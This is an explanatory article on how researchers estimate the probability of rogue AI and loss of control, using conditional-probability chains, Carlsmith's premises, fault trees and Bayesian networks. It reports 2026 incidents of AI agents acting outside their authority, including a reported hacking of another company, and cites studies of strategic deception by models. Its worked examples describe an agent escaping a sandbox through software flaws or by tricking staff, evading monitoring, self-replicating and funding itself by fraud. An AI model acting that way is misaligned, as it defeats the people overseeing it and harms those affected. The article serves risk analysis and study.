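# Estimating the Probability of Rogue AI and the Effect of Countermeasures

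## What is being estimated, and why the uncertainty is deep

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts against the will of the people responsible for it and resists or escapes their correction. Researchers, AI companies and governments try to estimate the probability that such a system will do lasting harm, and how far a given countermeasure would lower it. They have no past catastrophes to count, so they work from scenarios, simulations, near misses and expert judgement. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because of real disagreement, but also in good part because people use the same words for different events.

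In 2026, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) acted outside their authority. In the most prominent case, OpenAI's models hacked another company, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). People stopped the agents, and no permanent loss of control had been recorded as of the beginning of December 2026.

### What counts as loss of control

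Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Official definitions differ on whether a temporary loss counts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, uses the term in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, however briefly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term only where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that there be no clear path back, but includes cases in which people cede control passively, without an AI system trying to take it. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise*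 (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control, called the concept "poorly defined to date".

"Rogue" is also ambiguous. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls an autonomous system "potentially rogue" if it could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. This includes a system that a genocidal person builds on purpose. Such a system obeys its owner, so it is not rogue in the narrower sense of resisting the people responsible for it, and the two senses require separate estimates.

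The most careful attempt to sort the cases is a 2025 playbook from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrived at three degrees:

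- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain. Their examples are a coding system that deleted a database against instructions and a shopping agent that made a purchase without asking. They do not count Deviation as loss of control.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. The other four belong here.

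The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Scientific American described the disclosed damage from the 2026 break-in as limited, so by that measure it looks like a Deviation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts the break-in among "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

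The scale has no proper place for a system that does little damage but can never be switched off, which matters for estimation because such a system would still be a permanent loss of control. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes because persistence is hard to express in dollars, and they thought this was close enough for their 12 scenarios.

### Three nested events, a horizon and a condition

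Published figures show these differences. In lectures from November 2026, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discusses AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. His definition doesn't require deaths, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports an earlier figure of Christiano's alongside the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the probability of extinction. Others give only their "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation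 or humanity's loss of control over society.

| Who | Event | Horizon | Condition | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | None given | 15% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None given with the figure | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" | Wiblin |
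| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | None given | 10–20% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None given | Over 10% | Hindustan Times |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | "Catastrophic outcome" | None given | None given | 10–25% | Axios |

Three events, each a part of the one before, bring some order into such a list:

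- A: within the horizon, an AI system acts without authority from the people responsible for it.
- B: A happens, and people cannot regain control of the system.
- C: B happens, and at least a tenth of humanity dies as a result.

Every future that contains C also contains B, and every future that contains B also contains A, so a coherent forecaster cannot give C a higher probability than B, or B a higher probability than A. The probabilities must fall at each step unless the forecaster is certain that the milder event always leads to the worse one, and nobody has grounds for that certainty. People stopped the agents of 2026, which shows that A can happen without B. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that B can also happen without C, because a world in which humans can never regain control need not be one of extinction or catastrophe.

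How steeply the numbers fall depends on conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, and P(B | A) is the usual way to write the probability of B given A. Because the events are nested,

P(C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B).

With invented values of 90%, 10% and 30%, A has a probability of 90%, B of 9% and C of 2.7%. Three people who each report a different one of these numbers as "the risk from rogue AI" hold the same opinion. By a generous count, something close to A happens all the time. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, logged 11.3 "loss-of-control incidents" a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. A forecaster can learn very little about B from that count.

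Some bad futures fall outside these nested events. If people hand over their decisions bit by bit, no system ever has to act without authority, so the passive cases in the Singapore Consensus may never involve A. An AI could also kill a tenth of humanity before people shut it down, which would be a catastrophe without B. These futures need separate estimates.

A probability estimate also needs a time horizon. If the risk were the same every year, Christiano's 15% over three years would become 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, over Hinton's thirty years, and Hinton's 10–20% would become about 1–2% over any three years. The two men have different outcomes in mind, and the risk is surely not constant (Christiano himself puts much of it further out than the coming months). Still, a newspaper that prints 15% next to 10–20% makes the two estimates look similar when they are far apart.

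An estimate also depends on what it assumes developers will do. Christiano gave a figure of 15% in September and a coin flip in November, but the coin flip holds only if developers take the fastest and easiest route, and he hopes the real probability is much lower because they will not. To turn a conditional figure into an overall one, a forecaster has to say how likely each course of action is. If the fastest route has a probability of 20% and carries a 50% risk, and every other route carries 6%, the overall risk is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 14.8%. These inputs are made up and show only that the two figures are compatible. New events can also change how likely each route is. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anyone who had given an overall figure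 before that day had guessed, knowingly or not, how likely such delays were.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

Christiano acknowledges that these numbers are not based on a quantitative model or a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a rate. Any figure is a subjective opinion. Hinton has similarly described his own field's estimates as gut feeling.

An estimate is still possible, because a probability can measure how strongly a person believes something as well as how often it happens. Someone who gives a takeover a 15% probability should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 15 red balls among 100. Such beliefs are personal, but they have to obey rules. For example, an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it, and beliefs should change with new evidence according to Bayes' rule.

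The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The prior is the probability that a person gives a hypothesis before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Then

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the prior probability that a new AI system would resist correction if it got the chance is 5%. In a test, the system hides what it has done from its supervisors. Suppose also that a system that would resist is three times as likely to do this as one that would not. The odds then rise from 1:19 to 3:19, and the probability becomes 3 / (3 + 19), or about 14%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such systems, 50 would resist and 950 would not. If 60% of the systems that would resist and 20%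 of the others hide something in the test, that makes 30 and 190 systems, and 30 out of 220 is about 14%. The factor of three must be applied to the odds. Tripling the probability instead gives 15% here, which is close, but with a prior of 40% it would give 120%, when the correct answer is 67%.

The calculation is easy, but the likelihood ratio has no established value. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which they state is a grade of the evidence and not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, but it remained unclear whether the models were deceiving in pursuit of a goal or reproducing a pattern elicited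 by artificial prompts. We therefore don't know how often a harmless system would behave the same way. If it would do so as often as a dangerous one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%. The probability rises to 34% if a harmless system would do so only a tenth as often, since the ratio is then 10.

### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Some uncertainty comes from chance variation and would remain even for a person who knew everything about a system. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent with the same task may break a rule in one run and follow it in the next. If the agent has a 2% chance of breaking the rule in each run, a batch of 100 runs will contain two violations on average, but about 13% of such batches will contain none.

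Usually, though, the testers don't know that the rate is 2%. The rate has a definite value and an agreed meaning, and collecting more data reduces the uncertainty about it. Two violations in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, at 95% confidence. With 200 violations in 10,000 runs, the range narrows to between 1.7% and 2.3%.

Monte Carlo simulation is the standard way to carry both kinds of uncertainty through a calculation. The analyst gives each input a range of possible values, and a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each and calculates the result, many thousands of times. Suppose the probability of a rogue AI within ten years is between 10% and 50%, and the probability of failing to regain control of it is between 0 and 20%, with all values in each range equally likely. The product of the two averages 3%, but about a fifth of the results are below 1%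 and another fifth are above 5%, a spread that a single best guess would hide. The output is only as good as the ranges and the formula. If more capable systems are both more likely to go rogue and harder to recover, the two inputs rise and fall together. If they are perfectly correlated, the average rises to 3.7%, but the simulation will reflect this only if the analyst includes the correlation.

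Uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. Experts disagree, for example, about whether a future AI system far more capable than its overseers would resist correction once it could succeed. Some argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gather resources and prevent interference, so resistance would be something like the default. Others find the whole scenario implausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records both views and calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

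More testing resolved the uncertainty about the 2% rate, but it helps much less here. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible research practice may rule out realistic tests for the most dangerous properties, presumably because the surest way to learn whether a system would escape into the real world is to give it a real opportunity. Their 19 studies also covered only systems up to mid-2025, and results for those systems do not automatically apply to stronger successors.

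People also disagree about how to value the outcomes. Christiano regards a takeover that kills nobody as the end of human self-determination. Comparing B with C requires deciding how many deaths would be equally bad, and a forecaster's data are irrelevant to that judgment. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

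## From a scenario to a chain of conditional probabilities

One way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened is to describe a scenario in which it happens, break the scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each step. Suppose an AI company trains an agent that can install and run software on other people's computers. The agent copies itself to rented servers, pays for them with money from online fraud and stays hidden for a year. By the time people notice, there are too many copies to find.

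To get a probability out of this, an analyst first fixes an end event and a date. The end event could be B from the previous section (an AI system acts without authority and people cannot regain control of it), and the date could be the end of 2035. Next she lists the steps that have to happen on the way, and estimates each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. With invented figures:

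1. A developer builds a system that can keep itself running outside the developer's computers: 80%.
2. Given step 1, such a system tries to get out: 30%.
3. Given steps 1 and 2, a copy gets out: 20%.
4. Given steps 1 to 3, people never regain control of the copies: 25%.

The product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.2%. The rule behind it is the chain rule of probability, which extends the formula for A, B and C to any number of events:

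P(E₁ and E₂ and … and Eₙ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁ and E₂) × … × P(Eₙ | all the earlier events).

The rented servers, the fraud and the year in hiding are not on the list, because people could lose control without any of them. If the analyst added "the agent funds itself through fraud" as a fifth step with a probability of 30%, the product would drop to 0.36%. That would be a fair estimate for this story, but too low for the end event, since the agent could also earn money honestly or use stolen computers.

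Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, but it often makes it easier to believe. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its event was narrower. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, and people seem to judge a story's probability by its coherence. A chain of conditional probabilities counters this by making the analyst estimate how much each detail lowers the probability of the whole story.

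### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain for rogue AI is by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. It considers what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over people.

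Each of his probabilities assumes that the premises before it are true:

1. *Timelines, 65%.* It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. This is his own forecast of AI progress. He does not argue for it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own.
2. *Incentives, 80%.* There are strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for much of the work people want from AI. Most of the remaining 20% is for futures in which collections of specialised systems do that work instead.
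3. *Alignment difficulty, 40%.* It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to make a system safe in all possible circumstances. Making it safe in the circumstances it will actually meet, with monitoring and limits on its abilities, may be much easier. He also expects ordinary tests to expose many dangerous systems, unless they deceive the testers.
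4. *High-impact failures, 65%.* Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to take the risk and others to follow so as not to fall behind. On the other side, smaller failures would probably come first as a warning, and everyone has strong reasons to avoid a mistake of this size.
5. *Disempowerment, 40%.* The power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost its power. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is a long way from that, so people might still correct the problem.
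6. *Catastrophe, 95%.* The loss of power is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith says he has not thought much about this one.

The product is 5.1%. Without the last premise it is 5.4%, which is his estimate of the probability that humanity as a whole permanently loses control. That is a much more extreme event than B. The last premise, that this loss would be a catastrophe, is largely a judgement about value. It does not require anyone to die, so the 5.1% is not an estimate of C either.

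Carlsmith warns readers not to put too much weight on these numbers. When he used low-end and high-end values for all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Much of this instability comes from multiplying the six probabilities together. Six premises at 61% each give 5%, and six at 86% each give 40%, though either value is a fairly ordinary probability to assign to an uncertain premise.

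In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Many different changes to the premises could produce that increase. For example, raising Alignment difficulty to 60% and Disempowerment to 55% gives 10.6%. Treating Timelines and Incentives as certain comes close, at 9.9%, but this assumes that the other four figures stay the same. They might change, because if APS systems arrive early, people will have had less time to learn how to make them safe.

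### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities, and Carlsmith collected the results in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twelve reviewers gave an overall probability, with a median of about 3%. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to over 77% (Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long concerned with the dangers of AI).

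Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) reports their median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares them with his own estimates and those of three reviewers: Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

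| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
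| Overall figure given | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Because we multiply the premises' probabilities, the ratio between two people's products is the product of their ratios on each premise. Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times Garfinkel's. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5, Disempowerment 3.2, Timelines 2.6 and High-impact failures 1.8. Incentives and Catastrophe contribute little.

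The same method can be applied to a whole group by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and measuring how much of the variation in the total comes from each premise. Nine reviewers gave figures for all six premises, and all but Thorstad stayed within the range that the others regard as reasonable. Among those eight, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment each account for about a quarter of the variation, Timelines for a fifth, High-impact failures for a sixth, Catastrophe for a tenth and Incentives for less than 2%. Eight people are too few for exact shares, but Thorstad's extreme result also comes mainly from Alignment difficulty, where his figure is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's, and Disempowerment, where it is 80 times lower. The superforecasters give the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith does, but their overall estimate is lower, chiefly because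 they put Disempowerment at 5%.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can make such systems safe and whether they can recover if they fail. Much of that depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, thought correction would be relatively easy because he expected there to be many developers, better computer security and other AI systems to help. He therefore gave Disempowerment a probability of 20%. He made exceptions for an explosive jump in AI capabilities and for AI systems that deceive people in a coordinated way for a long time.

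A jump of that kind is close to what Soares expects in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that the power of an AI system grows in leaps as its thinking improves. An AI that gets 90% of the way to understanding how to build molecular machines may have none that work. Few systems would then be strong enough to do enormous damage but still weak enough for people to stop. Carlsmith replies that aeroplanes also either fly or don't, yet the first ones covered only hundreds of feet and took a long time to get good enough to cross the Atlantic. The answer depends on what dangerous abilities turn out to be like and whether people see weak versions first, so nobody can settle it by looking at the premises alone.

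Aschenbrenner gave the last premise 50%, partly because he thought the values of the AI systems in charge might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. The superforecasters gave it 40%. Unlike the earlier disagreements, Carlsmith sees this one as largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record gives little authority, and that seems right. It is therefore probably better to compare forecasts without the last premise, at Disempowerment, where the superforecasters' product is 0.5% and Carlsmith's is 5.4%.

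### The multiple-stage objection

Multiplying many numbers below one can make almost anything look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had got through four. A 50% chance at each of the other two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put his chance at about 75%.

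In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) quotes and answers Yudkowsky's diagnosis. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver imagined the later stages using his 2015 opinion of Trump rather than the opinion he would hold after watching Trump win four times. He argues that people find it hard to change their views as much in response to an imagined surprise as to a real one. He adds that people tend to give middling probabilities and overlook other routes to the same result, and that a sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

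The habit of giving middling probabilities causes the largest errors in long chains. If 20 steps each have a true conditional probability of 99%, the end event has a probability of 82%. An analyst who never goes above 90% will arrive at 12% at most, even though each of her 20 figures looks reasonable.

Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith's report, using the three-step version of the argument in its appendix. This version merges Incentives into Alignment difficulty and combines the last three premises into one. Carlsmith gives the three steps 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of just under 5%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%, and thinks even this is too low, partly because he suspects he has also fallen for the fallacy.

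Carlsmith had raised the problem himself and wrote the shorter version as a check. It's a weak check, because he deliberately made the two versions agree, as he more or less admits. His better answer is that a person who estimates the conclusion directly, or in very few steps, can easily forget how many things have to happen first.

Yudkowsky had also singled out Kaufman as an especially bad offender for breaking down the chances that a person frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional from the start, and that the alternative routes he knew of were too improbable to matter. He concedes that it is hard to imagine that several surprising things have already happened, and that his "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure in an early version. He still recommends the method, which businesses routinely use to estimate how many visitors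 to a website will buy something. According to Kaufman, they do much better with the steps than without. But businesses can also count their visitors at every step, and nobody can do the same for an AI takeover.

### Testing the objection and the reply

The chain rule is a theorem, so if the conditional probabilities are right, their product is right too, however many steps there are. The mistake must therefore be in the conditional probabilities, and a small example shows how it gets there.

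Suppose the world is either hard or easy, and the two are equally likely. In a hard world, where AI systems are difficult to control, each of three steps towards a catastrophe has a probability of 0.9. In an easy world each has a probability of 0.3. An analyst who doesn't know which world she is in gives every step the average, 0.6, and multiplies: 0.6³ = 22%. The correct answer is the average of the two products:

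½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.3³ = ½ × 0.729 + ½ × 0.027 = 38%.

The analyst went wrong at the second step. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably a hard one, since the step is three times as likely there. By Bayes' rule the odds of a hard world go from 1:1 to 3:1, and after a second step to 9:1. The true conditional probabilities are therefore

- 0.6 for the first step,
- 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 for the second, given the first,
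- 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 for the third, given both,

and 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 = 38%. The chain rule works perfectly here, as long as the probabilities rise along the chain. The error also grows with the number of steps. With six steps instead of three, the averages give 4.7% and the correct answer is 26.6%.

We can't tell from Carlsmith's figures whether he made this mistake. He meant them as conditional probabilities, but they don't show how fully he imagined that the earlier steps had already happened when he estimated the later ones. The reviewers' figures are some evidence that people think about the question roughly in terms of hard and easy worlds. Among the eight reviewers with complete figures, those who give Alignment difficulty a high probability tend to give Disempowerment a high one too (the correlation between the logarithms is about 0.7). If one general outlook drives both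 answers, someone who learns that alignment has proved difficult should become more pessimistic about the steps that follow.

An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. A failure that costs a trillion dollars would frighten governments, and they might recall products, ban some systems and agree on international rules. An analyst who estimates the probability of Disempowerment while picturing today's unprepared governments will then overestimate it. Silver's example lacks this effect, since Trump's early wins gave his opponents no new powers to stop him.

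There is a little direct evidence on whether splitting the scenario into steps lowers people's estimates. Garfinkel was surprised that his six figures came to 0.4%, because he would have predicted a couple of percent, and he accepts that the long chain may have biased him. Kokotajlo's six figures imply 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He already believed in the multiple-stage fallacy and deliberately corrected for it, so the gap is evidence of his opinion more than of a bias. Garfinkel's gap is better evidence of a bias, though it relies on one person's recollection.

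There is also a gap between the superforecasters' overall median of 1% and the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians for the premises. But we can't tell from a group's medians whether its members multiplied badly, because such a gap can arise even when everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters assign two steps probabilities of 50% and 50%, 100% and 40%, and 40% and 100%. The median for each step is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. The forecasters' own products are 25%, 40% and 40%, with a median of 40%.

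Yudkowsky's complaint about overlooked routes survives even if every conditional probability is perfect. The total probability of the end event is

P(end event) = P(end event by way of the chain) + P(end event by any other route),

and the chain only supplies the first part. The invented example at the beginning of this section already has such a gap, because a system could make itself impossible to shut down without ever leaving its developer's computers. Carlsmith acknowledges that his product is a lower bound. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, or deploy a dangerous one that nobody found attractive. An AI system could also take power quietly, through persuasion and economic pressure, without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for all such cases.

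Including other routes to catastrophe is a modest correction to an estimate of 5%, but it can matter more than the whole chain when the product is very small. Thorstad's estimate for the route in Carlsmith's argument is 0.00002%. If some other route had a probability of just 0.1%, it would be 5,000 times as probable, and Thorstad's estimate could be exactly right but almost irrelevant to the total risk.

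Soares also objects to the direction of the chain, because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needs six, each with a conditional probability of 65%, the probability of survival is 7.5% and that of catastrophe is 92%. Middling answers now make disaster look almost certain. The more sensible direction depends on the facts. If any one of many developers could cause the catastrophe alone, survival requires every one of them to be careful or somebody to stop the careless ones. If people get several chances to notice and repair a failure, the catastrophe requires all of those chances to go wrong.

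### An interactive model

In 2023 Martin, Chrisman and Englander turned Carlsmith's premises into a model that anyone can run in a web browser. They wanted people to argue about particular assumptions instead of defending a side. They had seen this work in a dispute over old oil platforms off California, where 20 of 22 organisations agreed on one plan after a model was introduced.

A user sets six sliders, one for each premise, and the model multiplies their values and shows the running product. Halving any slider halves the result, but raising a slider to 100% has a larger effect the lower it starts. Starting from Carlsmith's values, moving Catastrophe from 95% to 100% raises the result only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while moving either Alignment difficulty or Disempowerment from 40% to 100% raises it to 12.8%.

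The user can also load the reviewers' figures. With the median reviewer selected, the model gives about 9%, three times the median of the reviewers' own overall figures. The 9% is apparently the product of the median figures for each premise. Among the superforecasters, the product of the medians was instead lower than the median overall figure.

Two further settings go beyond Carlsmith's calculation. One lets the user weigh his chain against broader arguments, such as that humans displaced other species because they were more intelligent, or that past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong. The user decides how strongly each argument supports the risk and how much weight it gets, and those choices can change the result as much as the premises do. The other setting replaces each of the six figures with a range. As the ranges around Carlsmith's figures widen, the median result falls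 from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean, which serves as the overall probability when the inputs are uncertain, hardly changes.

The mean stays the same because the model draws the six inputs independently, so it would give 22% in the example of the hard and easy worlds. To get 38%, an analyst has to include the kind of world in the model as a separate cause, which a Bayesian network allows.

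## Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers who assess nuclear plants or aircraft usually draw branching diagrams rather than a single chain of steps, because an accident can have several causes and several outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) explains how fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks could be adapted to AI. All three can describe the same events, but a Bayesian network most easily represents a cause that affects several branches at once.

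### One escape in three diagrams

Suppose a company runs an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment on the company's own computers. The event to be explained is a copy of the agent getting out and running somewhere else. All figures in this example are invented.

A fault tree works backwards from the event to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it are necessary, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Here three things have to happen together:

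- The agent tries to get out: 10%.
- It finds a way out. Either it exploits a flaw in the software (20%) or it tricks an employee into giving it access (10%).
- The monitoring system misses the attempt: 30%.

If the causes are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each cause is absent, and subtracts the result from one:

P(way out) = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 28%

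P(escape) = 0.1 × 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.84%.

The tree also shows the smallest combinations of causes sufficient for the event, which engineers call minimal cut sets. This tree has two, one with the software flaw and one with the employee. Both include the failure of the monitoring system, so better monitoring would make both less likely.

An event tree works forwards from an event to its consequences. Suppose people find the escaped copy within a week in 60% of cases. If they do, they remove every copy 90% of the time, and if they don't, 50% of the time. The tree has four ends: found within a week and removed (54%), found within a week but not removed (6%), not found within a week but removed (20%), and neither (20%). People therefore lose control permanently in 26% of escapes. With a 0.84% probability of escape, the overall probability of a permanent loss is 0.0084 × 0.26 = 0.22%.

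A bowtie diagram has a fault tree to the left of a central event and an event tree to its right. It also marks barriers, which are countermeasures meant to stop a chain of events at a particular point. In an example by Touzet and colleagues, the central event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Preventive barriers such as adversarial testing are on the left, and mitigating barriers such as an internationally coordinated shutdown are on the right.

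A Bayesian network consists of events joined by arrows from cause to effect. Each event has a table with its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose a quarter of such agents are expert hackers, which helps them at three points:

| Event | Expert hacker (25%) | Other agent (75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a flaw | 56% | 8% | 20% |
| Monitoring misses the attempt | 75% | 15% | 30% |
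| People never remove every copy | 65% | 13% | 26% |

The averages and the other probabilities are the same as in the two trees, but an expert hacker now escapes with a probability of 4.5% and any other agent with a probability of 0.26%, for an average of 1.3%. The probability of a permanent loss is 0.76%, about three and a half times the probability from the trees.

The mistake in the trees is the same as in the example of the hard and easy worlds. If a copy has escaped, there is an 85% chance that the agent is an expert hacker, which raises the chance that people never remove every copy from 26% to 57%. An analyst could work this out by hand and write 57% into the event tree. A network calculates it automatically, but only if she has drawn the arrows. Networks also become laborious as causes are added, because each additional yes-or-no cause of an event doubles the number of rows in that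 event's table.

### From pathway diagrams to Pilditch's network

Barrett and Baum applied these tools to AI catastrophe in a 2017 model of pathways to artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than people. They used a fault tree to show how an AI that repeatedly improves itself could lead to catastrophe, and influence diagrams, which add decisions to a Bayesian network, to show where people could intervene. They did not estimate the probability of catastrophe, but their model provides a structure for doing so.

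The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) published a much broader map in 2022. It covered disagreements over how AI abilities will grow, whether training produces systems with goals of their own, and which safety research would help. Its software could take probabilities as inputs. Project members Martin and Englander later worked on the interactive version of Carlsmith's model.

Pilditch's essay *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* uses a Bayesian network of eleven yes-or-no variables to estimate the probability that a misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe. The result is 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. Pilditch, who specialises in modelling complex inferences and claims no expertise in AI, borrowed the network's structure from criminal law. The AI needs the means (enough power), a motive (misaligned goals) and an opportunity (a way around human control).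 It also has to exist, and people need an incentive to build and use it.

The central inputs for 2070 are enough to reproduce the result approximately:

1. Sufficient computing power is affordable (65%), somebody has a workable design (65%), and the systems around the AI are vulnerable enough for a catastrophe (20%). Together these come to 8.45%.
2. The AI has misaligned goals and can get around human control. Each has a probability of 80% if its users understand its surroundings poorly, and of 60% if they understand them well. Poor understanding has a probability of 40%, so both happen with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 47%.
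3. People build the AI anyway and the catastrophe follows. This has a probability of 73% if they can't recognise how dangerous it is, and 6% if they can. Pilditch considers the two cases equally likely, which makes about 40%.

The product is 1.6%. The published figure is slightly higher, probably because the simulation varies the inputs at random and a value close to zero has more room to rise than to fall.

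Shared causes greatly affect the estimate. A workable design is necessary for the means, the motive, the opportunity and the AI's existence. An analyst who multiplied the overall probabilities of these and of the incentive, as if they were independent, would get only 0.5%. The network corrects this by counting each shared condition only once.

Pilditch's network may still treat two related conditions as independent. Carlsmith gave a single 65% probability that the systems would be both possible and affordable to build. Pilditch uses 65% for affordable computing power and another 65% for a workable design, with no arrow between them. Money and talent probably drive both, and if the two always occurred together, the result would rise from 1.6% to 2.4%. The shared causes in the network raise Pilditch's estimate, so it is lower than Carlsmith's 5.1% because of its inputs.

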